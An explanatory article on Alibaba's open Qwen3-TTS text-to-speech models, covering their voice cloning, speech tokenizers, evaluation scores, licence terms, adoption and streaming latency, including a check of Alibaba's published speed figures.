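# Qwen3-TTS: Alibaba's open speech model with voice cloning

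## What did Alibaba release in January 2026?

Qwen3-TTS is a family of text-to-speech (TTS) models, which turn written text into spoken audio. Qwen, the AI model team of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, released five models on 22 January 2026 for anyone to download under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. The models generate speech in ten languages and can start producing audio before they have received all the text. Some copy a person's voice from about three seconds of recording, and one creates new voices from written descriptions.

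Alibaba had already sold speech synthesis under the Qwen name in 2025, through its cloud service. Customers could use models such as Qwen-TTS and Qwen3-TTS-Flash but not download them. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls Qwen3-TTS "the first text-to-speech model in the Qwen series", which is true only of dedicated speech models with public weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

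### Speech as a row of codes

For decades, engineers built synthetic voices either by splicing together snippets of recorded speech or by using two programs in sequence. The first program predicted which frequencies would be loud at each moment of a sentence, and the second turned that prediction into sound. A new voice usually took hours of studio recordings from a single speaker.

The approach behind Qwen3-TTS comes from language modelling. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from everything before it. This works badly for raw audio, because one second of a typical recording holds 24,000 measurements of the sound wave, and the model would have to predict them all. A speech tokenizer, also called a neural codec, reduces the number of predictions. Half of this neural network cuts audio into slices and replaces each slice with one or more codes, and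 the other half turns codes back into sound. Each code is the number of an entry in a fixed list of vectors, called the codebook. A language model can then learn to predict the next code from the text and the codes so far.

The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple version of this design in an unrelated speech model, which takes text and an optional voice recording and produces audio codes. It uses 50 codes per second of audio, each from a list of 65,536. Ten seconds of speech is therefore 500 codes, compared with 240,000 measurements in a 24 kHz recording. The tokenizer Alibaba released uses only 12.5 steps per second, but each step has 16 codes.

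The optional recording makes cloning possible. If the model receives a few seconds of someone's speech along with the new text, it can speak the text in that person's voice. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in early 2023 with a system called VALL-E, which needed a three-second sample. The usual term is zero-shot voice cloning. "Zero-shot" means that the model was not trained on the person's voice and the user does no further training for it. Engineers call the recording the reference clip.

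### Two ways to score a synthetic voice

Almost every comparison of these systems rests on two numbers. The first is the word error rate (WER), which measures whether the voice said the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and a program compares the transcript with the text that the model was supposed to read:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the text

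Suppose the text is "the train leaves at nine from platform two", which has eight words, and the recogniser returns "the train leaves nine from platform too now". It dropped "at", swapped "two" for "too" and added "now". That makes three errors in eight words, a WER of 37.5%. Lower is better, and good systems score far below this example. The best English result Hu and colleagues report for Qwen3-TTS is 1.24%, or about one error per eighty words. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, testers often count characters instead.

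The measure can also count errors the voice didn't make. The two words in the "too" example sound the same, but the score still counts a mistake. At error rates near 1%, such recogniser errors can make up a good part of the total, so small differences between systems mean little.

The second number, speaker similarity (SIM), measures whether the clone sounds like the right person. A network computes a speaker embedding from each recording, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. SIM is the cosine similarity between the embedding *a* of the clone and the embedding *b* of the real voice:

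SIM = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / 25 = 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and higher is better.

SIM depends heavily on which network computes the embeddings. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) tried to find his own voice in a podcast episode by comparing two-second windows of the episode with a recording of his conference talk. The embeddings that Qwen3-TTS uses for cloning failed entirely at this, but they got 98% of the remaining windows right when he used 20 seconds of the same episode as the reference. ECAPA, a network built for verifying speakers, got 97% right with the conference recording. Embeddings can evidently capture the microphone and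 the room as well as the voice. SIM scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same network, and preferably similar recordings.

The two numbers are useful mainly together, because a perfectly clear voice that sounds like the wrong person still gets an excellent word error rate (WER). Neither measures how natural the speech sounds to listeners.

### The five models

On the project page, Qwen (2026) listed one speech tokenizer, the 12Hz tokenizer, and five models built on it. The "B" in their names stands for billions of parameters, the numbers in a model's weights. All five models stream audio and cover the same ten languages: Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, German, French, Russian, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian. They differ in where the voice comes from and whether a user can direct the delivery with an instruction such as "very happy".

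| Model | Where the voice comes from | Style instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B Base | A reference clip | No |
| 1.7B CustomVoice | Nine preset voices | Yes |
| 1.7B VoiceDesign | A written description | Yes |
| 0.6B Base | A reference clip | No |
| 0.6B CustomVoice | Nine preset voices | Disputed (see below) |

Alibaba's documentation is inconsistent about the last entry. The project page and the technical report list no instruction control for the 0.6B CustomVoice model, but Qwen advertises the feature on the model's page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and includes sample code for an angry tone. The code may well run without having much effect. Someone who depends on style control is safer with the 1.7B version.

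The nine preset voices lean towards Chinese:

| Voice | Native language | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Vivian | Chinese | Young woman, bright and a little edgy |
| Serena | Chinese | Young woman, warm and gentle |
| Uncle_Fu | Chinese | Older man, low and mellow |
| Dylan | Chinese (Beijing dialect) | Young man, clear |
| Eric | Chinese (Sichuan dialect) | Lively man, slightly husky |
| Ryan | English | Man, dynamic and rhythmic |
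| Aiden | English (American) | Man, sunny |
| Ono_Anna | Japanese | Woman, light and playful |
| Sohee | Korean | Woman, warm and emotional |

Every voice can speak all ten languages, but Qwen recommends using each voice in its native language. No voice is native to German, French, Russian, Portuguese, Spanish or Italian, so a user who wants a native voice in one of those languages has to clone or design it.

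The models are small by current standards. The developer Simon Willison, in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, lists the two Base models as downloads of 4.54 GB for the 1.7B version and 2.52 GB for the 0.6B version. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the 0.6B model shows 0.9 billion parameters, presumably because the name counts only the language model at its core. Outside developers have shrunk the files further. CrispASR's *Qwen3-TTS 12Hz 1.7B Base*, a conversion for a different speech program, is 1.9 GB when compressed, plus a separate tokenizer download.

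Files of this size fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Willison tried the model in a free web demo on the day it was released. He recorded himself reading the "about" page of his website, and the model read Alibaba's announcement in his voice. He concluded that anyone with a graphics card and a few gigabytes of memory, or just a web browser, could now clone a voice. Alibaba also sells access to Qwen3-TTS through its cloud service, with separate interfaces for preset voices, cloning and voice design.

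### The 25Hz models that did not come

Hu and colleagues list ten models in their overview, twice as many as Qwen released. Five are the models above, and the other five use a second tokenizer, which takes 25 steps per second. These five are Base and CustomVoice models in both sizes, plus a 1.7B model called VoiceEditing. Hu and colleagues write in the abstract that they release "both tokenizers and models" under Apache 2.0, and in the introduction they promise the complete family.

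The project page never matched the abstract. Qwen listed only the 12Hz branch there and promised the other models "in the near future". Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, was also narrower than the abstract. It called the "multi-codebook" series open-sourced, which means only the 12Hz branch. The technical report seems to have been released in a hurry, because it still has the placeholder "x" where the number of preset voices belongs.

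No 25Hz model appears to have followed. In April 2026 the repository's documentation on Mintlify, a hosting service for software manuals, still had the same five models and the same promise. In late October Ronacher reviewed Qwen's options for custom voices in a blog post and named Base, CustomVoice and VoiceDesign models, none of them from the 25Hz branch. His list may not be complete, but he had a particular reason to notice a 25Hz release, because he wanted to clone a voice and then tell it to whisper or sound sad, and he found no documented way to do both. In the overview by Hu and colleagues, VoiceEditing is the only one of the ten models with both abilities.

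The release omits the 25Hz branch, the one that made fewer word errors in Alibaba's own test of long passages. Outsiders therefore cannot download and test the models behind the 25Hz figures in the technical report's tables.

A late release looks unlikely, since Alibaba has moved on to a newer line of speech models. It launched that line on 20 July 2026, according to 第一财经's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026). The tokenizer described in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) also produces 12.5 steps per second.

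### What the licence allows, and what Alibaba kept

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the models without paying Alibaba or asking its permission. It also covers any of the contributors' patents that the released work would otherwise infringe. Anyone who redistributes the models must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they have changed. Alibaba offers no warranty and grants no right to its trademarks.

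Hobbyists took the terms at face value. ComfyUI Wiki's *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen3-TTS* (2026), posted on the day of the release, has free commercial use, local deployment and further development among the things users may do. All of these have since happened:

- The hosting company behind DeepInfra's *Qwen3-TTS* page sells access to the model for $20 per million characters of text.
- A robotics firm trained the 1.7B Base model further to give its spoken-dialogue system a single Mandarin service voice, and published the result as X Square Robot's *X2Streaming-TTS-1.7B*.
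- The publisher of zenlm's *zen3 tts custom voice* modified the 1.7B CustomVoice model and put it out under a new name, with the credit to Alibaba that the licence demands.

Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, unlike the terms some AI companies attach to their models, so the licence does not stop a user from impersonating someone. It also does not give anyone a right to another person's voice, because Alibaba can waive only its own claims. Whether a particular clone is lawful depends on other rules.

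The release is only partly open source. Qwen published the weights, the software for running them and a guide to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new recordings. It did not publish the training data. Hu and colleagues report using more than five million hours of speech but do not name the sources of the recordings. The project page does not include code for the original training. Outsiders can therefore adapt the models but not rebuild them, and they cannot check whether the recorded speakers agreed to this use or whether the training data includes recordings from the public test sets.

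### Early uptake

Qwen created the project's repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, on 21 January 2026. On 4 February, it had 6,807 stars (bookmarks by users) and 824 forks (copies that others can modify), according to *Qwen3-TTS* (2026), its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects.

In March 2026, Qwen's Hugging Face page for the 0.6B CustomVoice model showed 268,660 downloads over the previous month. By August, the monthly figure had grown fivefold to 1,343,473. The 0.6B Base model, which clones voices, had 534,049 monthly downloads in August.

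These download counts overstate the number of people involved. Qwen's software fetches the weights automatically when a program first loads a model, so a company that starts a hundred new servers may add a hundred downloads. Counts of derived models are harder to inflate by accident. In August, Hugging Face listed 19 fine-tuned versions of the 0.6B Base model, which is the one that clones voices, and only five of the more heavily downloaded CustomVoice model. That fits Qwen's presentation of Base as the starting point for people who want to train a voice of their own.

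## How does the system turn speech into tokens and back into sound?

Alibaba designed two tokenizers for Qwen3-TTS and had to decide how much of a recording the tokens should preserve. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, tokens that capture little beyond the words cannot carry enough expression. If they capture every acoustic detail, a language model has trouble predicting them, and its mistakes pile up over a long passage. The 12Hz tokenizer, the one Alibaba released, keeps far more of the sound than the other.

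### Rounding to the nearest entry

The first half of a tokenizer, the encoder, turns each slice of audio into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Vector quantization then replaces this vector with the most similar entry in the codebook:

*k* = the *i* that minimises |*x* − *e*ᵢ|²

Here *x* is the vector from the encoder, *e*ᵢ is entry *i* of the codebook, and *k* is the code. The tokenizer keeps only *k*. Its second half looks up entry *k* and decodes from it, so the difference between *x* and the entry is lost. A code from a codebook of 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048.

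The model learns the codebook's entries during training. Docs.rs' *qwen_tts 0.1.0*, an outside developer's version of the model in the Rust programming language, computes each entry as a running average of the encoder vectors that were closest to it. Most entries are therefore near the vectors that speech produces most often.

A single codebook gives a rough match, and every additional bit of precision doubles its length. Residual vector quantization avoids this by using several codebooks in a row, each of which encodes the error that the previous ones left. Take the vector (7.4, 2.7) and three codebooks with four entries each:

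| Codebook | Entries | Still to encode | Nearest entry | Total so far | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (8, 0), (0, 8), (8, 4) | (7.4, 2.7) | (8, 4) | (8, 4) | 1.43 |
| 2 | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (−0.6, −1.3) | (−1, −1) | (7, 3) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, −0.3), (−0.3, 0.3), (−0.3, −0.3) | (0.4, −0.3) | (0.3, −0.3) | (7.3, 2.7) | 0.10 |

The codes are 4, 4 and 2, the positions of the chosen entries in their lists. The decoder looks up the three entries and adds them, which gives (7.3, 2.7). In general, with *r*₁ = *x* and *q*ⱼ as the entry of codebook *j* nearest to *r*ⱼ, the procedure is

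*r*ⱼ₊₁ = *r*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ

and the decoder's approximation of *x* is the sum of all the *q*ⱼ.

The three codebooks in the example store 12 vectors in total but can represent 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different points. The saving grows quickly with size, and fifteen codebooks of 2,048 entries store 30,720 vectors but can represent 2¹⁶⁵ combinations, far more than any single list could hold.

### Inside the 12Hz tokenizer

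Alibaba modelled the 12Hz tokenizer on Mimi, a codec that Défossez, Mazaré, Orsini and colleagues built for a spoken-dialogue system (*Moshi*, 2024). Alibaba describes its own version only briefly, so some of the details below come from Mimi and may differ in Qwen's. The two differ at least in size, since *RubatoCodec* (Arata, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports 153.7 million parameters for Qwen's tokenizer and 79.3 million for Mimi.

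A recording passes through the tokenizer in four steps:

1. The encoder reads the sound wave and produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds, or 1,920 measurements at 24 kHz. Mimi's encoder does this with a series of convolutions, which shorten the signal by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2.
2. One codebook of 2,048 entries supplies the first code, which engineers call the semantic code.
3. Fifteen more codebooks of the same size supply 15 acoustic codes by residual vector quantization.
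4. The decoder looks up all 16 entries and combines them by addition. A small convolutional network then turns the result into 80 milliseconds of sound.

Alibaba's account is ambiguous about how steps 2 and 3 fit together. It describes the acoustic codebooks as refining what the semantic codebook missed, which suggests a single chain of 16. In the code at Docs.rs, the two parts process the same encoder vector in parallel, as they do in Mimi. Défossez and colleagues chose this arrangement after trying a single chain and finding that training its first codebook to represent speech sounds made the audio worse. They suspected that this training made the first codebook capture the audio less accurately, which also hurt the later codebooks because they encoded only what the first had left out.

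The teacher is WavLM, a speech model trained on unlabelled recordings. While Mimi trains, WavLM processes the same audio and produces 50 vectors per second, which the training program averages down to 12.5. The program penalises the first codebook whenever its output points in a different direction from WavLM's. WavLM uses audio from before and after each moment, so it would not work in a live system, but the finished tokenizer runs without it.

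Two further training signals push the output to sound right. The first is adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell reconstructed speech from real recordings, and the tokenizer learns to make it fail. The second is a multi-scale mel-spectrogram loss. A spectrogram shows how loud each frequency is at each moment, and the mel version spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The loss adds up the differences between the spectrograms of the original *x* and the reconstruction *x̂*:

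*L* = Σ |*S*ₙ(*x*) − *S*ₙ(*x̂*)|

Each *S*ₙ is a mel-spectrogram computed with windows of *n* measurements. Short windows show exactly when a sound starts, and long windows separate nearby pitches, so the sum measures errors in both timing and pitch. Alibaba does not give its window sizes. The version in MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026), a competing system, uses seven sizes, from 32 to 2,048 measurements.

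Both halves of Qwen's tokenizer are causal, meaning they use only current and earlier audio. The encoder can produce codes while someone is still speaking, and the decoder can turn each group of 16 codes into sound without waiting for the next. The live speech generation described in the next section depends on this.

### What the "semantic" code carries

*Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that Mimi and three other codecs represent words that sound alike, such as "accept" and "except", as much more similar than words that mean the same thing, such as "big" and "large". The paper concluded that the word "semantic" is misleading for the first code in such tokenizers, which is usually said to carry the language while the other codes carry the voice. Distillation from WavLM had given Mimi's first codebook information about pronunciation,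 and the acoustic codebooks also held a good deal of it.

An experiment by Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, also suggests that the codebooks' roles overlap. When they replaced Mimi's first codes with arbitrary numbers, the audio still sounded very similar to the original. When they overwrote several codebooks at once, the speech became noisy and some words unintelligible. This seems to have been an informal listening check on Mimi with eight codebooks. Still, the result makes sense for a parallel design, because the acoustic codebooks receive the full vector and can therefore encode the words too.

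The same is probably true of Qwen's tokenizer, which has 15 acoustic codebooks compared with Mimi's seven. If so, the first code matters more for the language model than for the decoder, because the language model predicts it before the other 15 and so roughly determines which sound comes next.

### The 25Hz tokenizer

Alibaba built the unreleased tokenizer from a speech recogniser, Qwen2-Audio. This earlier model accepts audio and answers in text, and Alibaba modified its audio encoder in two stages.

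In the first stage, the team added a layer that changes the number of time steps and a vector quantization layer with a single codebook of 32,768 entries, then continued training the model to transcribe speech. The codes sit in the middle of the encoder, so all the information used for the transcript has to pass through them. This favours codes that distinguish words and discard much of the voice.

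The second stage restores some of the lost information about the voice. Alibaba added a decoder that reconstructs the mel-spectrogram from the codes, and trained everything together. Codes that lack pitch or timbre information cause large reconstruction errors, so the model learns to include it.

Turning these codes into sound takes more work than in the 12Hz tokenizer, because a single code per 40 milliseconds leaves most of the detail open. Alibaba uses flow matching to fill it in. In the common straight-line version of this method, the training program mixes a real mel-spectrogram *m* with random noise *z*:

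*y*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *z* + *t* *m*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the real spectrogram. A network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the speech codes, and learns to predict *m* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the spectrogram. To generate speech, the system starts with fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. The resulting spectrogram is plausible and fits the codes, but it may differ from that of the original speech.

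A diffusion transformer (DiT) makes these predictions. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and "diffusion" refers to generating data by gradually removing noise. A second network, a vocoder called BigVGAN, then converts the mel-spectrogram into an audio waveform.

A transformer normally attends to the whole sequence, which would rule out streaming. Alibaba therefore divides the codes into blocks and limits the DiT's attention to the current block, the three before it and the one after it. (The technical report gives the total as four blocks, but these add up to five.) Needing the next block adds delay in live use, because the language model has to produce it before the current one can become sound.

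### Fewer steps but more bits

The names "12Hz" and "25Hz" suggest that the 12Hz tokenizer compresses speech more. It has half as many time steps, but it uses far more bits:

- **12Hz:** 12.5 steps × 16 codes × 11 bits = 2,200 bits per second
- **25Hz:** 25 steps × 1 code × 15 bits = 375 bits per second

The 12Hz tokenizer uses nearly six times as many bits per second of speech as the 25Hz tokenizer. An uncompressed 24 kHz recording at 16 bits per measurement takes 384,000 bits per second, about 175 times as many as the 12Hz codes and 1,024 times as many as the 25Hz codes.

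The two decoders differ largely because their codes carry different amounts of information. The 12Hz codes carry 176 bits for every 80 milliseconds of audio, which is enough for a lightweight network to rebuild the sound in one pass. The 25Hz codes carry 30 bits over the same time, so the DiT has to generate the missing detail.

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* claims in its abstract that the 12Hz tokenizer achieves "extreme bitrate reduction". That is true compared with ordinary audio files, but not compared with Alibaba's own 25Hz tokenizer or most of the rivals in its reconstruction test.

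### How much of the sound survives

For that test, Alibaba encoded and decoded 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook readings, and compared the results with the originals. It used four main measures, all of which are better when higher:

- **PESQ** compares the reconstruction with the original and predicts how listeners would rate its quality. Engineers developed it for telephone networks. The wideband version, used here, gives about 4.64 to a perfect copy.
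- **STOI** estimates how intelligible the speech is. It checks whether the loudness in each frequency band rises and falls as it does in the original. A perfect copy scores 1.
- **UTMOS** is a neural network that predicts how natural listeners would find a recording, on a scale from 1 to 5. It never compares the recording with the original.
- **SIM** is the speaker similarity explained earlier, here between the original recording and its reconstruction.

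The bitrates in this table follow from the number and size of each tokenizer's codebooks:

| Tokenizer | Bits per second | PESQ | STOI | UTMOS | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 12Hz | 2,200 | 3.21 | 0.96 | 4.16 | 0.95 |
| Mimi, 16 codebooks | 2,200 | 2.88 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 0.87 |
| FireRedTTS 2 | 2,200 | 2.73 | 0.94 | 3.88 | 0.87 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4,000 | 2.60 | 0.92 | 3.90 | 0.85 |
| X-codec | 1,000 | 2.68 | 0.86 | 4.11 | 0.84 |
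| XY-Tokenizer | 1,000 | 2.41 | 0.91 | 3.98 | 0.83 |
| X-codec 2 | 800 | 2.43 | 0.92 | 4.13 | 0.82 |

Qwen's tokenizer scores best on every measure. The fairest comparisons are with Mimi and FireRedTTS 2, which use the same number of bits. The last three tokenizers in the table use less than half as many, so their lower scores are weak evidence of worse design. The increase in speaker similarity from 0.87 to 0.95 matters most for a cloning system, because the system cannot later restore a voice that the tokenizer has altered.

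Outside measurements support these figures. MOSI.AI, which was promoting its own tokenizer and had no reason to overstate Qwen's performance, tested Qwen's tokenizer on the same LibriSpeech recordings. It got a PESQ of 3.19 and the same STOI and SIM scores as Alibaba. Qwen's tokenizer did worse in MOSI.AI's Mandarin test, with 2.62 on PESQ and 0.88 on SIM. Higgs-Audio-Tokenizer and MiMo-Audio-Tokenizer, which had lower PESQ scores than Qwen's in English, scored slightly higher on PESQ in Mandarin. The Mandarin recordings come from a different collection, so the language may not be the cause.

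Part of the tokenizer's PESQ lead over Mimi may be inaudible. When Défossez and colleagues trained Mimi without a spectrogram loss, using only the discriminator, automatic scores fell sharply but listeners rated the audio much higher. Alibaba kept the spectrogram loss, so its training rewards something close to what PESQ measures. It reports no listening test of the tokenizers that could show whether the gap is audible.

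UTMOS also needs some caution, because a codec can score highly by cleaning up a recording as well as by copying it faithfully. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) describes codecs whose decoders push speech towards the clean recordings they trained on, which makes it sound more natural but moves it further from the original.

Alibaba's claim to the best reconstruction did not last long. In February 2026, MOSI.AI reported a PESQ of 3.41 at 2,000 bits per second, although its tokenizer has 1.6 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Qwen's. By June, *CleanCodec* (2026) reported results competitive with those of Qwen's tokenizer, while using about a third as many codes per second.

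### What the second training stage cost

Alibaba tested the 25Hz tokenizer differently, by measuring how well a recogniser can transcribe speech from its codes. *Scaling Speech Tokenizers with Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common form of this test, in which researchers train a language model to turn the codes into text. If the codes don't distinguish two words, the model can only use context to choose between them.

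The table shows error rates in percent on two public collections of read speech, Common Voice and Fleurs. The last row shows another tokenizer that runs at 25 steps per second, from Alibaba's CosyVoice speech system.

| Tokenizer | Common Voice English | Common Voice Chinese | Fleurs English | Fleurs Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 25Hz, after stage 1 | 7.51 | 10.73 | 3.07 | 4.23 |
| Qwen 25Hz, after stage 2 | 10.40 | 14.99 | 4.14 | 4.67 |
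| CosyVoice S3 (6,561 entries) | 10.67 | 7.29 | 6.58 | 4.43 |

The second stage raised the error rate on all four sets. On Common Voice English it rose from 7.51% to 10.40%, a relative increase of 38%. Alibaba calls the drop in accuracy "mild" and describes it as a deliberate trade-off. The codes now carry more information about the voice, and with only 15 bits per step, that leaves less room for information about the words. The finished tokenizer still makes fewer errors than CosyVoice's on both English sets, but twice as many on Common Voice Chinese.

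The explanation is plausible, but Alibaba measured only the increase in errors. It published no reconstruction scores for the 25Hz tokenizer and no speech model trained on the first-stage codes, so readers can't tell how much expression was gained in exchange. It also ran no recognition test on the 12Hz tokenizer. No tokenizer test therefore covers both designs, so they can be compared only through the complete speech models.

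A larger codebook can ease the trade-off. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Alibaba's newer speech model, returns to a single codebook but keeps 12.5 steps per second. Halving the steps from 25 made recognition worse, but enlarging the codebook largely compensated. As the codebook grew from 6,561 to 59,049 entries, the error on Common Voice English fell from 15.40% to 12.52%. In a cloning test, speaker similarity on English rose from 0.62 to 0.77.

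That tokenizer uses only about 200 bits per second, even fewer than the 25Hz one. According to *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026), the flow-matching network in its decoder receives the language model's internal vectors instead of the codes, so details of the voice no longer have to pass through the codebook.

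## How does it generate speech in real time, and how fast is it?

In a live conversation, Qwen3-TTS has to produce audio faster than the listener hears it. Ideally, it also starts before the text is complete, because a chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer.

### Text and audio side by side

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes Alibaba's dual-track design, which puts text and audio codes next to each other. Each time step joins a text token (a word or part of a word) with audio codes "along the channel axis", much as each moment of a stereo recording has a left and a right channel. A simple speech model instead works on one long sequence, with the whole text first and the audio codes after it, so it can't start on the audio until the text has ended.

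VoxServe (2026), a project that builds software for running speech models, describes each step as taking in one text token and 16 audio codes. Here is a simplified version for the sentence "the train leaves at nine from platform two", with one token per word:

| Step | Text going in | Codes going in | Audio coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | Start marker | 0–80 ms |
| 2 | train | The 16 codes from step 1 | 80–160 ms |
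| 8 | two | The 16 codes from step 7 | 560–640 ms |
| 9 | Placeholder | The 16 codes from step 8 | 640–720 ms |

The sentence takes perhaps two and a half seconds to say, or about 31 steps, but the model has all the text after eight steps. Because the text arrives faster than the model speaks it, the audio from step 8 is part of an early word, not "two". The model learns during training to track which word it is saying.

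The speech model has to wait if text arrives too slowly. It uses one text token per step, so the program writing the text must supply about 12.5 tokens for every second of audio, which most chatbots can do. VoxServe handles shortfalls by selecting, at each moment, the requests that have enough text to continue.

Generating speech before the full text arrives can worsen intonation, because the melody of a sentence depends on how it ends. For example, "you're leaving" sounds different if a question mark follows, and the model may not have received that yet. Qwen's code can also load the full text before generating any audio. The software package *Faster Qwen3-TTS*, written by the developer Andi Marafioti, does this by default because it improves intonation and consistency. Loading the full text first did not change the speed or the wait for the first audio on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming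 graphics card. Feeding the text gradually is therefore worthwhile only when the text is still being written.

### Sixteen codes per step

Two networks share the work of predicting the codes. The backbone, a 28-layer transformer based on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, predicts the first code of each step. A much smaller five-layer transformer, the multi-token prediction (MTP) module, fills in the other 15. Despite its name, it predicts them one at a time, and each prediction depends on the codes before it:

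*P*(*c*₁, …, *c*₁₆) = *P*(*c*₁ | *h*) × *P*(*c*₂ | *h*, *c*₁) × … × *P*(*c*₁₆ | *h*, *c*₁, …, *c*₁₅)

Here *c*₁ to *c*₁₆ are the codes of one step, and *h* is the backbone's vector summary of the text so far and all earlier audio.

Ten seconds of speech takes 125 steps of 16 codes each, or 2,000 codes in total. The backbone runs 125 times and the MTP module runs 1,875 times. If the backbone, a large transformer, had to predict every code one after another, it would run 2,000 times.

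The small module still takes more time than the large one. Marafioti timed one step of the 0.6B model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots:

| Part of the step | Ordinary code | With CUDA graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 75 ms | 12 ms |
| MTP module, 15 codes | 190 ms | 26 ms |
| Overhead | 65 ms | 16 ms |
| **Total** | **330 ms** | **54 ms** |

Each step produces 80 ms of audio, but the ordinary code takes about four times that long to run it on this machine, which is too slow for live speech. Most of that time is wasted because each step consists of roughly 500 small jobs for the graphics processor (GPU), which finishes them faster than the Python program can send new ones. A CUDA graph, a feature of Nvidia's software, records the whole series of jobs once and replays it as a single command.

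The MTP module is also sensitive to rounding. In vLLM-Omni, an open-source program for running speech and multimodal models on servers, fast 16-bit arithmetic gave slightly different results from the reference code. According to vLLM (2026), these differences could add up over dozens of steps and affect the sound, so the developers switched some of the module's calculations to 32-bit precision.

### Where the 97 milliseconds come from

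Alibaba advertises a latency "as low as 97ms". This is the first-packet latency, the time from the start of a request until the first piece of audio is ready. The language model takes 93 ms and the tokenizer's decoder takes 4 ms. The figure applies to the 0.6B model with a single request.

The table gives both parts and their sum in milliseconds, including the figures for the unreleased 25Hz models:

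| Model | 1 request | 3 requests at once | 6 requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12Hz 0.6B | 93 + 4 = 97 | 174 + 5 = 179 | 294 + 5 = 299 |
| 12Hz 1.7B | 97 + 4 = 101 | 190 + 5 = 195 | 328 + 5 = 333 |
| 25Hz 0.6B | 113 + 25 = 138 | 198 + 62 = 260 | 334 + 147 = 481 |
| 25Hz 1.7B | 125 + 25 = 150 | 222 + 62 = 284 | 376 + 147 = 523 |

The larger 12Hz model is only 4 ms slower for a single request, so latency is a poor reason to choose the smaller one. The number of simultaneous requests affects latency far more. The 0.6B model takes three times as long to start with six requests as with one.

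Alibaba ran the test on "a single typical computational resource", which could be almost any GPU, and used an internal version of vLLM, the server program that vLLM-Omni extends, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement exactly. The 97 ms figure also excludes network delay and everything that happens before the text reaches the speech model. In a voice assistant, recognising the user's speech and starting to write an answer can easily take longer than that.

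### Why the 25Hz models start later

The 25Hz models need more tokens before they can produce any sound, because their decoder needs the next block as well as the current one. Each block holds eight tokens, so the language model must generate 16, enough for 640 ms of speech, before the decoder can turn the first eight into a spectrogram.

Those eight tokens cover 320 ms. The vocoder needs 130 ms of tokens beyond the audio it produces, so the first packet holds only about 190 ms of audio. After that, every eight new tokens yield a full packet of 320 ms.

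The 12Hz decoder could produce sound after a single step, but Alibaba groups four steps (320 ms of speech) into each packet because very small packets create too much scheduling work.

### A mismatch in Alibaba's speed figures

Alibaba also reports a real-time factor (RTF), which is the computing time divided by the length of the audio produced. Below 1, the model generates speech faster than it plays. For the 0.6B model with one request, Alibaba lists 19 ms of language-model time per packet, 4 ms of decoding and an RTF of 0.288. But with 320 ms of audio in each packet, the RTF should be much lower:

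(19 + 4) / 320 = 0.072

The published figure fits a packet of 80 ms, which is one step:

(19 + 4) / 80 = 0.288

All six RTFs for the 12Hz models fit 80 ms in this way, though one has a small rounding discrepancy. The six RTFs for the 25Hz models fit their stated 320 ms.

The latency table helps to settle which packet size Alibaba used. The language model's time before the first packet consists of a start-up cost, mainly for processing the prompt, and the time for the steps themselves. The start-up cost should be similar in both branches, since they use the same kind of backbone. This table subtracts the time for the steps from the first-packet time of the 1.7B models, on the assumption that the listed 12Hz times are for one step each and that the first packet contains four:

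| Model | 1 request | 3 requests | 6 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12Hz, 4 steps | 97 − 84 = 13 ms | 190 − 96 = 94 ms | 328 − 128 = 200 ms |
| 25Hz, 16 steps | 125 − 112 = 13 ms | 222 − 128 = 94 ms | 376 − 170 = 206 ms |

The start-up times match almost exactly, and those of the 0.6B models are nearly as close. If the first 12Hz packet held only one step, the 12Hz times would be 76, 166 and 296 ms, far from the 25Hz values. The first packet therefore probably held four steps, and the "per packet" column probably gives the time for a single step.

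If so, the 97 ms figure is correct, and the published RTF is roughly right or slightly too high. Decoding four steps together would give an RTF of (4 × 19 + 4) / 320 = 0.25. Anyone who plans a service from the listed 19 ms per 320 ms packet would overestimate the model's speed by a factor of about 3.5. The same arithmetic suggests that a first packet of one step could be ready in about 40 ms (17 ms to start up, 19 ms for the step and 4 ms to decode it).

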